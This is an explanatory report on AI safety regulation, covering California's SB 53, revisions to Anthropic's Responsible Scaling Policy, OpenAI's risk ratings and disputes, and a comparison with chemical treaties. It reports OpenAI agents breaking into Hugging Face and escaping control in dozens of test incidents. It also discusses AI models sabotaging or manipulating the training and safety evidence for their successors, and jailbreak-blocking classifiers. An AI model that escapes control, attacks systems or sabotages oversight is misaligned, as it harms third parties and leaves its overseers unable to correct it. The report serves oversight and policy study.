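When Anthropic published its compliance framework, it argued that SB 53 prevents developers from quietly abandoning their commitments as models improve or competition intensifies. On this view, the law sets a minimum standard, so a careful developer can keep its safeguards with less fear that a rival will drop the same ones unnoticed. The opposing view is that companies respond to enforceability by promising less in the binding document and moving their more ambitious commitments to one they can change freely, as the economics of promise-writing predicts.

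Zhu's study offers some evidence on whether companies can still drop promises quietly. Zhu looked at eight revisions for which the developer had published some explanation, and checked whether someone reading only that explanation would learn that a given commitment had changed, and in which direction. The reader would have missed 64 percent of the 392 material changes. In about half of those cases, the explanation named the general topic but not the particular change or its direction. Companies were also less open about weakenings, of which the reader would have missed 70 percent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings.

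These figures did not improve after SB 53 took effect. The share of unidentified changes was 60 percent in the three revisions before January 2026 and 67 percent in the five after it. This comparison is an imperfect test of the law, which probably did not cover some of the later revisions. Anthropic had classed its policy as voluntary, and the Korean company Naver may never have trained a model large enough to be covered. Without those two companies, the share is still 66 percent for Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft together.

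The coding is a weakness of the study. AI models did the first pass and the reliability checks, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. The coders also disagreed fairly often about whether an explanation was specific enough to count. When two other models recoded a sample, the share of unidentified changes fell by a few percentage points, which would not change the overall findings.

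A company can therefore satisfy the 30-day rule and still leave readers unaware of much of what it changed. Zhu suggests requiring developers to list each changed commitment and the direction of the change. In the one case the study checked in full, a marked-up copy showed all five material changes, while the written summaries published with it left out two.

Even the minimum commitments in Anthropic's legal document are hard to inspect. The document's changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but the company has withdrawn the first three, so outsiders can read Anthropic's account of the changes but can't compare the texts. The Attorney General could presumably demand the old versions, so the state may be better able than the public to hold Anthropic to those commitments.

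The argument that the law diluted voluntary commitments rests mainly on timing. In December 2025, Anthropic made clear that its Responsible Scaling Policy was not its legal framework, and two months later it dropped the policy's pledge to pause development. If the policy had been its SB 53 framework, the pledge would have become enforceable on January 1, 2026. Anthropic could still have withdrawn it, though, as long as it published the new text and a justification, and it published a long explanation anyway. It also attributed the decision to competition from other developers, which it would have faced with or without SB 53.

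One set of promises went in the opposite direction. Zhu found that Anthropic had moved its commitments on security audits from its voluntary policy to its compliance framework, where breaking them can now bring a penalty. Anthropic's explanation of the revision did not mention this change, although it made the promises more enforceable. Moves between documents were rare, accounting for eight of the 187 commitments that Zhu counted as weakened, removed or relocated in the eight revisions with an explanation. Companies mostly weakened promises by rewording or deleting them in the original document.

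The evidence so far suggests that the law has set a low minimum standard more than it has made developers less ambitious in general. Developers must have a framework and cannot openly ignore it, but they can weaken its requirements with a month's paperwork. Splitting the documents prevented the law from making Anthropic's voluntary promises more enforceable than they had been in 2025, though it did not make them less so. Other companies may copy the approach if they see a rival penalised for an ambitious promise.

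### Which measures came from the law

SB 53 cannot take credit for the existence of most safety frameworks. All five of the developers compared here were on METR's list of twelve companies that had published one before the law took effect. Anthropic described the new duties as practices that responsible developers already followed. Some measures, however, could hardly have existed without a statute:

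| Measure | Before the law | What the law changed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | All five developers had one | The state can seek a penalty for breaking it |
| Report with each new model | Leading developers published them voluntarily | Compulsory, with an account of outside evaluators' involvement |
| Summary of risks from internal use | The state had no channel for receiving it | A regular confidential report to the state |
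| Incident reports | Companies chose whether and when to disclose | A deadline of 15 days, for a narrow class of incidents |
| Reasons for changing a framework | Some companies gave them and xAI did not | Compulsory within 30 days |
| Protection for staff who report risks | Company policies and general employment law | Specific protection, and an anonymous channel at every large developer |
| Independent yearly audit | No state required one | Compulsory in Illinois from 2028 |

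The reports on internal use are the clearest addition. Until 2026, a company could train a model, use it for months on its own research and tell nobody outside about the risks. One of the models involved in the Hugging Face break-in had not been released at the time, which shows why this stage matters. But the reports are confidential and exempt from public-records requests, and the state will publish only anonymised totals on incidents, starting in January 2027, so the public will struggle to judge whether the reports lead anyone to act.

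The law may also have encouraged some voluntary measures. Anthropic's new public risk reports cover some models that it uses only internally, and they explain why the company decided to go ahead with development and release. According to Williams and Freund, no other frontier company explains such decisions in a structured way. They also note that the reports broadly match what companies are already expected to tell regulators under SB 53 and the EU Code. Once a developer has to produce the analysis for the state, publishing a version of it takes less work. Anthropic might have introduced the reports anyway, since it presented them as compensation for looser promises elsewhere.

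The EU's influence is harder to isolate. Several developers added harmful manipulation or loss-of-control risks to their frameworks in 2025. Google added a section on manipulation to its framework that September, two months after the Code was published. It may have done so because of the Code, because its researchers had become more worried, or both.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' promises, made an early accusation under SB 53. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and as a precaution treated it as the company's first model to reach the High level in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards at that level against misalignment, in which a model acts contrary to its developer's intentions. It alleged that OpenAI broke the law by releasing the model without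 those safeguards.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as calling for those safeguards only when a model had both High cyber ability and the ability to work on its own for long periods, and its tests had not shown that this model could do so. It also acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

The dispute shows a difficulty with enforced self-regulation. A court would have to interpret rules that the defendant wrote, probably with less precision than a statute. Courts often read an unclear contract against the side that drafted it, but they tend to be more cautious when the result is a penalty. A developer therefore has some reason to keep its wording vague. Even so, OpenAI had to defend its reading of the framework as a matter of legal compliance, which an accusation could not have made it do in 2025.

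California's main case so far concerns the break-in at Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) described the subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents. Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. The complaint alleges that about 700 agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days, and that OpenAI had ignored warning signs. It also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, only 27 of which it had publicly disclosed, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

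OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News that the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand what went wrong. The company's other steps include publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered the office's detailed questions about other incidents.

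The claims in these reports rest on laws that are older and more general than SB 53. One claim is that OpenAI's testing was a public nuisance, meaning it interfered with rights that a whole community shares. The other is that the company broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Under these laws, Bonta does not have to show that the break-in meets SB 53's narrow definition of an incident, or that OpenAI broke a particular sentence of its framework. He can also ask a court to make the company change how it works and surrender profits, whereas SB 53 provides only for a civil penalty.

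The penalty under the Unfair Competition Law is $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. If it counted each of a million misled users, the total would be $5 billion. California courts have sometimes counted by the number of people deceived, so this older law could cost OpenAI far more than the AI statute.

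On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. A case would normally start with a request for information. The company must answer truthfully and completely, and it can be fined for a misleading answer even if its model complies with the Act. If the information is not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint experts to do it. In California, by contrast, SB 53 gives no agency the right to test a model, and investigators rely on subpoenas.

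### Whether the law should require adequate safeguards

Critics object that a developer can obey these laws without being safe, because SB 53 penalises developers for breaking their safety commitments but not for making weak ones. For example, two developers who find that their models could help a novice make a biological weapon can both comply, even if one's framework requires strong safeguards and the other's requires only a memo to the chief executive.

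This objection applies less to Europe. The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to mitigate systemic risks and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Signatories to the Code must also conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable before they release a model. They set their own criteria for acceptable risk, but the Commission can challenge their conclusion and order further safeguards. The EU therefore has a legal basis for judging whether safeguards are adequate, though regulators have little experience of applying it to AI.

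Defenders of the California approach reply that legislators do not yet know enough to write a good standard. A fixed requirement could soon be obsolete, or could force companies to spend money on the wrong safeguard. Publishing frameworks and reporting incidents should show which methods work, so that a later law can require them. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, his message, quoted by the California State Assembly, called for rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He then convened experts whose report shaped SB 53.

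That argument depends on the process producing usable evidence and on legislators returning to the subject. SB 53 only partly provides for these. Much of the reporting is confidential, and explanations of revisions can leave out the details. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year to the definitions of which models and developers the law covers, but not to what those developers must do.

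Anthropic's position has moved towards stronger rules. Its 2025 proposal for a federal law emphasised transparency and warned against locking in technical methods. In June 2026, it proposed that developers should have to show how they had mitigated catastrophic risks and answer to a government agency that could act on the results (Anthropic, 2026). The agency would be able to block dangerous deployments, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. An agency with this power would have to judge whether safeguards were good enough, which SB 53 does not require.

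The suit against OpenAI may give California a judgement on adequacy sooner. To decide the nuisance claim, a court would have to consider whether OpenAI's precautions were sufficient for the danger, regardless of what its framework promised. A ruling for the state would give every developer a reason to consider precautions beyond those in its own framework, but a settlement could end the case without setting a standard.

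## When admitting a danger triggers a costly duty

Under an if-then commitment, a developer judges whether its own model has crossed a capability threshold. If crossing it obliges the company to build costly safeguards or stop training, the company gains by concluding that the model falls short. This incentive can bias the judgement even if everyone is honest, because the tests leave room for interpretation, and people who know the consequences may ask for more evidence before concluding that the model has crossed the threshold.

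Suppose a developer would lose $50 million in lawsuits and lost customers if its model had crossed a danger threshold and the company had failed to declare it. Declaring would cost $20 million and avoid that loss. On financial grounds alone, the company would declare only if it put the chance that the model had crossed above 40 percent, because 40 percent of $50 million is $20 million. If declaring cost only $2 million, it would declare at anything above 4 percent. If the tests were so imprecise that the chance could be anywhere from 10 to 60 percent, a company facing the $2 million cost would declare whichever figure it believed. But if declaring cost $20 million, the company could defend either decision and would have a reason to prefer the lower figure.

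A rule can reduce this bias by making the response cheaper or by increasing the loss from a missed declaration. If that loss were 200 instead of 50, the company would declare at 10 percent even with the expensive response. A rule can also let someone other than the company decide whether to declare.

The best-documented example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Its history shows the effect of rigid consequences, but because the policy was never legally binding, it is only indirect evidence of what would happen if a law imposed them.

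### Anthropic's thresholds from 2023 to 2025

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. More capable models needed a higher level, and Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. The policy defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) recalled that it had hoped to fill in the higher levels later. It had also hoped that crossing a threshold would produce evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act.

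The second version, released in October 2024, replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). This change favored caution because an inconclusive result no longer counted as a pass. But it also gave the company more discretion, since the decision depended more on the quality of an argument that the company wrote and judged itself.

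Anthropic also downgraded one threshold in that version. A model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help had required stricter safeguards, but now required only further testing and preparation. The company explained that this ability, at the level first chosen, did not justify ASL-3.

The company was fairly open about minor failures at this stage. Its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) lists several from the first year, including a round of tests finished three days late and some tests that omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Admitting these failures had little consequence for the company because none of them required it to hold back a model.

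In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also split its threshold for automated AI research in two. A model would cross the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate AI development.

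### Where the trigger worked

In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4, mainly to stop people with basic scientific training from using the model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the threshold requiring them. Its models were passing most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such trials finished.

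Here Anthropic accepted a costly duty on uncertain evidence, despite the incentive to avoid it. Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise such policies in 2023 and later led the revision of Anthropic's, thinks the company would not have protected its models as well without something like the policy. The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Researchers prioritised them largely because the policy required resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions.

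Teams other than the classifiers' developers had to run them in the company's products without slowing the products down, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and decide who should get exemptions. Those teams had other priorities and did not all agree on what was dangerous. A published requirement gave them a common goal, and an officer responsible for the policy could press them to meet it. Even so, Karnofsky is unsure whether the result justified the effort.

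He is more doubtful about the policy's effect on security. It led Anthropic to concentrate on protecting model weights, including by limiting how quickly data can leave its network. He worries that this drew attention away from less glamorous improvements that would have protected the company against many kinds of attack.

Anthropic also narrowed the security standard eight days before it activated ASL-3 and had to meet that standard. Version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect on May 14, 2025, excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that the standard had to stop. The previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic gave a substantive reason for the change, that would-be weapon makers were more likely to get dangerous help through a jailbreak than through stolen weights. The timing still shows that a developer that writes its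 own rules can adjust the required safeguard as well as the finding that triggers it.

### Pressure at the higher thresholds

The requirements attached to the next thresholds were harder to meet. Most people at Anthropic understood them to include protection against state-backed hackers. According to Karnofsky, the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way to be ready by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or slowing it about as much. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that the highest of its five security levels was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

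Declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could therefore have severely damaged Anthropic. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that its safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He does not think this pressure led Anthropic to make an unreasonable decision.

Karnofsky was well placed to observe this pressure, but he was also defending a revision he had pushed for, and the pressure was one of his main arguments for it. Still, the admission doesn't flatter Anthropic, his employer, which is a reason to believe it. Nobody outside the company has shown that it misjudged a model because of this pressure.

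Anthropic's public statements confirm that the decisions were becoming more subjective. On February 10, 2026, the company said that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do all the work of an entry-level researcher, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". If the model had crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. But it had already promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Anthropic therefore had much less incentive to deny a crossing, since it would have to do similar work either way.

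No law was involved. The main penalties Anthropic faced for ignoring its policy were embarrassment and objections from its own staff, and these were enough to create the pressure Karnofsky describes. If a statute had required the pause, declaring the danger would have hurt the company at least as much. But a statute could also have penalised a false denial or let a regulator test the model, and Anthropic's policy did neither.

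### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026, two weeks after the statement on Opus 4.6. It mainly changed what happens when a model crosses a threshold:

| Danger | Earlier consequence | Consequence under version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Help for people with basic training to make chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | The same safeguards, whatever rivals do |
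| Help for expert teams to make far more destructive weapons | Stronger safeguards, mostly undefined, or a pause | Safeguards of ASL-3 strength for more kinds of use, and proposals to governments |
| Sabotage by AI systems in sensitive positions | No separate threshold | A public account of the models' abilities and how the company monitors them |
| AI that does an entry-level researcher's work | A written case that the company had reduced the risk | None, because the threshold is gone |
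| AI that dramatically accelerates research | Stronger safeguards, mostly undefined, or a pause | Work on listed safety goals, and public reports with outside review |

Anthropic moved the more demanding safeguards, such as security against theft by states, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, but did not lower any safeguard already in place. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

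The new policy also lets Anthropic admit a risk without automatically having to stop work. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from rivals' models. If it relies heavily on the comparison with rivals to justify going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must approve the report.

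Karnofsky expects staff to be more honest in these reports than they could have been when a finding of danger might have stopped development. However, Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, point out that a pause would alarm people more than a report in which a developer admits unacceptable risk but defends a release. A developer that gives up revenue provides evidence that it believes its own warning. If developers can admit danger without pausing, they may do so more often, but each admission will be less convincing.

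### Whether the old pledge was a commitment

Critics of version 3.0 argue that a company has not committed to pausing if it can delete that promise whenever it becomes inconvenient. Some had expected Anthropic to revise the details of its safeguards but keep the basic rule that it would stop if it could not make a model safe enough. One critic recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company's hands. Others said people had chosen jobs partly because of the policy.

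Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) gave grounds for this reading because it began by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Critics also noted that Anthropic's leaders and staff stood to make a great deal of money from continued development.

Karnofsky replied that the company had always been free to revise the policy and had always said so. He accepted that the company was responsible for making the policy seem more binding, and said he would have argued for a far less ambitious first version if he had known how people would treat later changes. He also denied that the company could revise it at any time, saying that he began pushing for this change in February 2025 and it took a year of work.

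His main argument was that announcing a pause while the evidence was still ambiguous would make Anthropic look alarmist, encourage its competitors and win little support for regulation. He did not rule out that pausing alone might someday be right, but doubted anyone could specify the conditions in advance.

The critics are right that Anthropic withdrew a promise people had reasonably relied on. That doesn't mean it was never a commitment, since any voluntary pledge can be withdrawn. The year of internal effort suggests that even an unenforceable promise can be hard to abandon. But the promise did not hold when the company expected to reach the point where it would matter most.

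Williams and Freund at first viewed the revision rather negatively but became more positive as they studied it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They wished Anthropic had made more promises within its own power, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without adopting the new reports.

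In their view, a company that blames competition for its limits should campaign harder for regulation, and Anthropic's efforts in early 2026 fell short of what its own reasoning called for. Anthropic has since done more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed principles for AI legislation and wrote that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model that looks wrong.

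### Escape clauses in practice

Anthropic's old policy already contained an escape clause, and Williams and Freund trace how it broadened. In 2023 it applied only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI could help prevent. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection, but it would then have to argue to the US government for regulation.

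METR originally gave stricter advice on such clauses, recommending that a company using one tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its development was no longer safe. Anthropic never used its clause, because it rewrote the policy first. Karnofsky feared that using the clause would show other developers that they could drop inconvenient promises without alarming anyone. Critics could make much the same objection to a rewrite. But rewriting the policy, unlike using the clause, did not oblige Anthropic to press the US government for regulation.

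Version 3.0 reversed the arrangement, so that Anthropic has no duty to delay except in two situations, both involving a model that crosses the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

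Neither duty covers the situation that worries Anthropic most, a close race in which some competitors are careless. Both also depend on facts about rivals, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either applies. Han and colleagues' model of an AI race, in which careful developers match each other's restraint, also depends on knowledge about rivals.

Other companies also attach conditions to their commitments. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind describes some of its safeguards as recommendations for the industry, and says its own adoption of them may depend on what others do.

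### Anthropic's declaration of November 2026

Less than nine months after dropping the pause, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated research. This partly tests Karnofsky's claim that companies are more likely to admit a danger when doing so has less burdensome consequences.

By then Anthropic had revised the threshold several times. Version 3.0 set it at compressing two years of progress into one, and version 3.1 specified that this meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In Anthropic's example, computing power and training efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold improvement. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold improvement. In July 2026, the company added that it would not count AI's contribution if overall progress stayed constant or slowed, even if progress would have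 been much slower without AI.

METR then spent eleven weeks investigating the company's research with access to internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Staff with access to the best internal model thought it made them about twelve times as productive, so the result depends heavily on whether productivity or progress is measured. On the chosen measure, the increase was so close to a doubling that the data could not establish whether the pace had doubled.

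Anthropic's public position changed within days:

- On November 2, in documents for its stock-market listing, the company said it might soon meet the threshold. It also admitted that it had not always noticed significant acceleration promptly, UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports.
- On November 5, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. One of METR's researchers, Ajeya Cotra, went further. Thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes her view that the company appeared to have crossed it already.
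- On November 9, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain.
- On November 10, it told investors that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, it based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, and not on what it had observed in current ones.

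Zinner notes that the last two statements are compatible because the policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration. The distinction could still matter because the policy requires an outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that crosses the threshold, and Anthropic could argue that no existing model does.

The sequence fits Karnofsky's account, because the same declaration would have implied stronger safeguards or a pause under the old policy. Under the new one, the declaration mainly committed Anthropic to projects it had already started. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows that the company had finished one of them, an automated search for jailbreaks, on October 6, almost three months early.

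But other pressures also changed. An outside group had just published figures that made a denial harder to defend. The announcement also came in a prospectus, and American securities law lets investors sue over material misstatements and omissions in such documents. A binding duty to disclose may therefore have encouraged the admission, even though the policy was voluntary. Investors may also have welcomed the news as a sign of technical progress. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* put the start of public trading at November 19, nine days after the announcement.

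Outsiders cannot fully check the judgement because Anthropic redacted much of METR's analysis of what was driving the acceleration. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said publishing it would help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify.

Later that month, Anthropic also slowed down. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* reports that Amodei announced a six-week delay to new models, until January, which the company would extend if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. Anthropic had already given up its promise to pause, but it chose to delay and controlled how long the delay would last.

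### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" ratings

OpenAI kept rigid consequences in its framework and still declared that models had reached its thresholds:

| Declaration | Rating | What the framework required |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | High in biology and chemistry | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before release |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | High in cybersecurity | The same for hacking, with a dispute over whether safeguards against misalignment were also necessary |
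| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Critical in cybersecurity | Safeguards during development as well as before release |

OpenAI made both High declarations as a precaution, without conclusive evidence that the model had reached that level. It was similarly cautious with Astra at first, saying in August 2026 that it could not rule out the Critical level. In cybersecurity, that level includes models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI confirmed the rating on September 1. Axios reported that the company would restrict Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

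These cases show that developers sometimes declare a danger even when doing so triggers a costly duty. They weaken Karnofsky's argument less than they seem to, because OpenAI could meet the requirements and still sell the product. It began releasing Astra two days after the Critical rating, with the most dangerous abilities restricted. Anthropic was in a similar position when it activated ASL-3, since the required safeguards were expensive but feasible. The pressure Karnofsky describes came from thresholds that required safeguards nobody knew how to build in time.

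OpenAI would also have struggled to deny Astra's hacking ability after its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. The public record is biased too, because it omits threshold crossings that companies should have declared but didn't. And a company can admit that a model crossed a threshold but dispute which safeguards this requires, as OpenAI did in its argument with the Midas Project over GPT-5.3-Codex.

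### Which dangers the frameworks cover

A developer can also avoid a costly duty by leaving a danger out of its framework. In 2025 and 2026, the three companies with the oldest frameworks moved in different directions:

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage or deception by AI | Separate category added in February 2026 | Research topics since April 2025, without thresholds | Added in February 2025 |
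| Persuasion or manipulation | Not covered | Removed in April 2025 | Added in September 2025 |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Removed in February 2026 | Moved to research topics in April 2025 | Covered since February 2025 |

OpenAI explained that it sets thresholds only for dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing risks, and either sudden or irreversible. It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Five months later, Google DeepMind made manipulation a category with its own threshold, citing its research on how AI systems manipulate people. The two companies were responding to much the same evidence, so they probably disagreed more about which policy should cover the danger than about whether it existed.

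Anthropic gave no reason in version 3.0 for removing radiological and nuclear weapons. Williams and Freund suggest it may have come to think these risks were unlikely to end in catastrophe. The risks remain in its separate compliance framework, so the removal did not end its legal duties. Anthropic explained its reasoning on sabotage more clearly, arguing that models used widely inside an AI company could manipulate how it trains their successors, or the evidence it uses to judge whether they are safe.

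Anthropic also changed what counts as crossing an existing threshold. In February 2026, its category for novel weapons covered models that could significantly help expert teams make chemical or biological weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Under the definition in force since May, a model must be able to replace the scarce experts such a project would otherwise need, but the weapon need only be about as destructive as COVID-19. Anthropic said the new definition better matched the danger it was worried about.

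Most of the new categories came with light duties. Anthropic must describe the risk of sabotage and how it monitors for it, but does not have to adopt any set safeguard. OpenAI's research topics resemble what environmental regimes call emerging issues. Such a category lets a developer recognise a danger before anyone has agreed on a remedy, but no rule in OpenAI's framework requires the company to move a topic onto the list that has thresholds.

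## How binding chemical treaties add new substances

Governments have been adding chemicals to binding treaties since 1990. Some of these treaties impose much heavier duties than others, so comparing their records can test the claim that legal force makes states reluctant to recognise new dangers.

The Stockholm Convention, adopted in 2001, requires its parties (member states and the European Union) to eliminate or restrict persistent organic pollutants. These are toxic chemicals that break down slowly, build up in living things and travel far from their source. The Rotterdam Convention, adopted in 1998, requires countries to share information about listed chemicals and to export them only to countries that consent, but it does not ban any.

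If heavy duties discouraged listing, Stockholm's parties should reject more candidates than Rotterdam's. In fact they reject far fewer:

| Meeting | Stockholm candidates listed | Rotterdam candidates listed |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 of 1 | 2 of 7 |
| 2023 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 7 |
| 2025 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 10 |

The outcomes appear in *2025 Conferences of the Parties to the Basel, Rotterdam, and Stockholm Conventions* (2025), a report by the International Institute for Sustainable Development, which follows environmental negotiations. The table exaggerates the gap because a chemical that isn't listed under Rotterdam usually returns at the next meeting and is counted again. Even counting each chemical once, Rotterdam's parties listed only five of the 13 they considered at these meetings.

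### Listing under the Stockholm Convention

Any party can propose a chemical. The POPs Review Committee, a group of experts appointed by governments, then examines it in three stages. The final decision belongs to the Conference of the Parties, where all the member governments meet every two years. PFOA, a chemical used in non-stick coatings and firefighting foam, took about four years to get from proposal to listing:

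| Step | What happens | PFOA |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A party submits evidence on the chemical | European Union, 2015 |
| Screening | The committee checks whether the chemical has the properties of a persistent organic pollutant | October 2015 |
| Risk profile | The committee judges whether the danger calls for global action | September 2016 |
| Risk management evaluation | The committee compares possible controls, their costs and the alternatives | October 2017, with more work on exemptions in 2018 |
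| Decision | The parties decide whether to list the chemical and which uses to exempt | May 2019, with eight exemptions |
| Entry into force | The listing takes effect one year after the United Nations formally notifies the parties | December 2020 |

At the screening stage, the committee looks for persistence, build-up in living things, long-range transport and evidence of harm. A chemical counts as persistent if, for example, half of it remains after two months in water or six months in soil. The committee considers costs only after deciding whether the chemical is dangerous enough for global action. Under the Convention, a lack of full scientific certainty must not stop a proposal at the risk-profile stage.

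The committee can be slow. It reviewed short-chain chlorinated paraffins, a widely used group of industrial chemicals, for ten years before recommending them for listing. Stockholm's high success rate therefore applies only to candidates that have passed a long review.

The parties to the Stockholm Convention try to agree on each listing by consensus, but if that fails they can adopt it by a three-quarters majority, not counting abstentions. The parties have usually followed the committee's advice on whether to list a chemical. The committee recommended nine chemicals before the 2009 meeting, according to the Secretariat's *Proposal to amend the annexes of the Stockholm Convention* (2008), and the parties listed all nine. The treaty began with 12 substances and covered 37 by June 2025, according to the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the Triple Conference of the Parties* (2025).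 Other counts are lower because some entries cover whole families of chemicals.

Parties to the Stockholm Convention must stop producing and using the chemicals listed in Annex A and must restrict the production and use of those in Annex B. DDT is in Annex B because some countries still need it to control the mosquitoes that spread malaria. Annex C covers chemicals that form unintentionally, for instance during combustion.

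### Exemptions and refusals

The *2001 Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2001, copy from the Centre for International Law) allows a party that cannot immediately stop using a chemical to register for a specific exemption, if the listing offers one for that use. An exemption normally expires after five years, and the parties can extend it by up to five more. The register is public, so other governments can see which parties still use which chemicals. Once no party is registered for a particular exemption, no party can register for it again.

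In 2025, South Korea asked for more time to replace certain firefighting foams containing PFOA. Its exemption for these foams was due to expire in June 2026. Many governments were uneasy, but they agreed to extend the exemption until June 2030. According to the Council of the European Union, this was the first extension in the treaty's history.

A party can also refuse a listing altogether by declaring, within one year of the official notice, that it cannot accept the change. It can withdraw the refusal later. Japan refused the PFOA listing in November 2020, three weeks before the listing took effect, and accepted it in February 2025. The European Union refused the listing of the flame retardant HBCDD in 2014 because its own legislation was not ready, then accepted it 17 months later. Both cases appear in the United Nations' *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants*, the official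 record of the treaty's membership.

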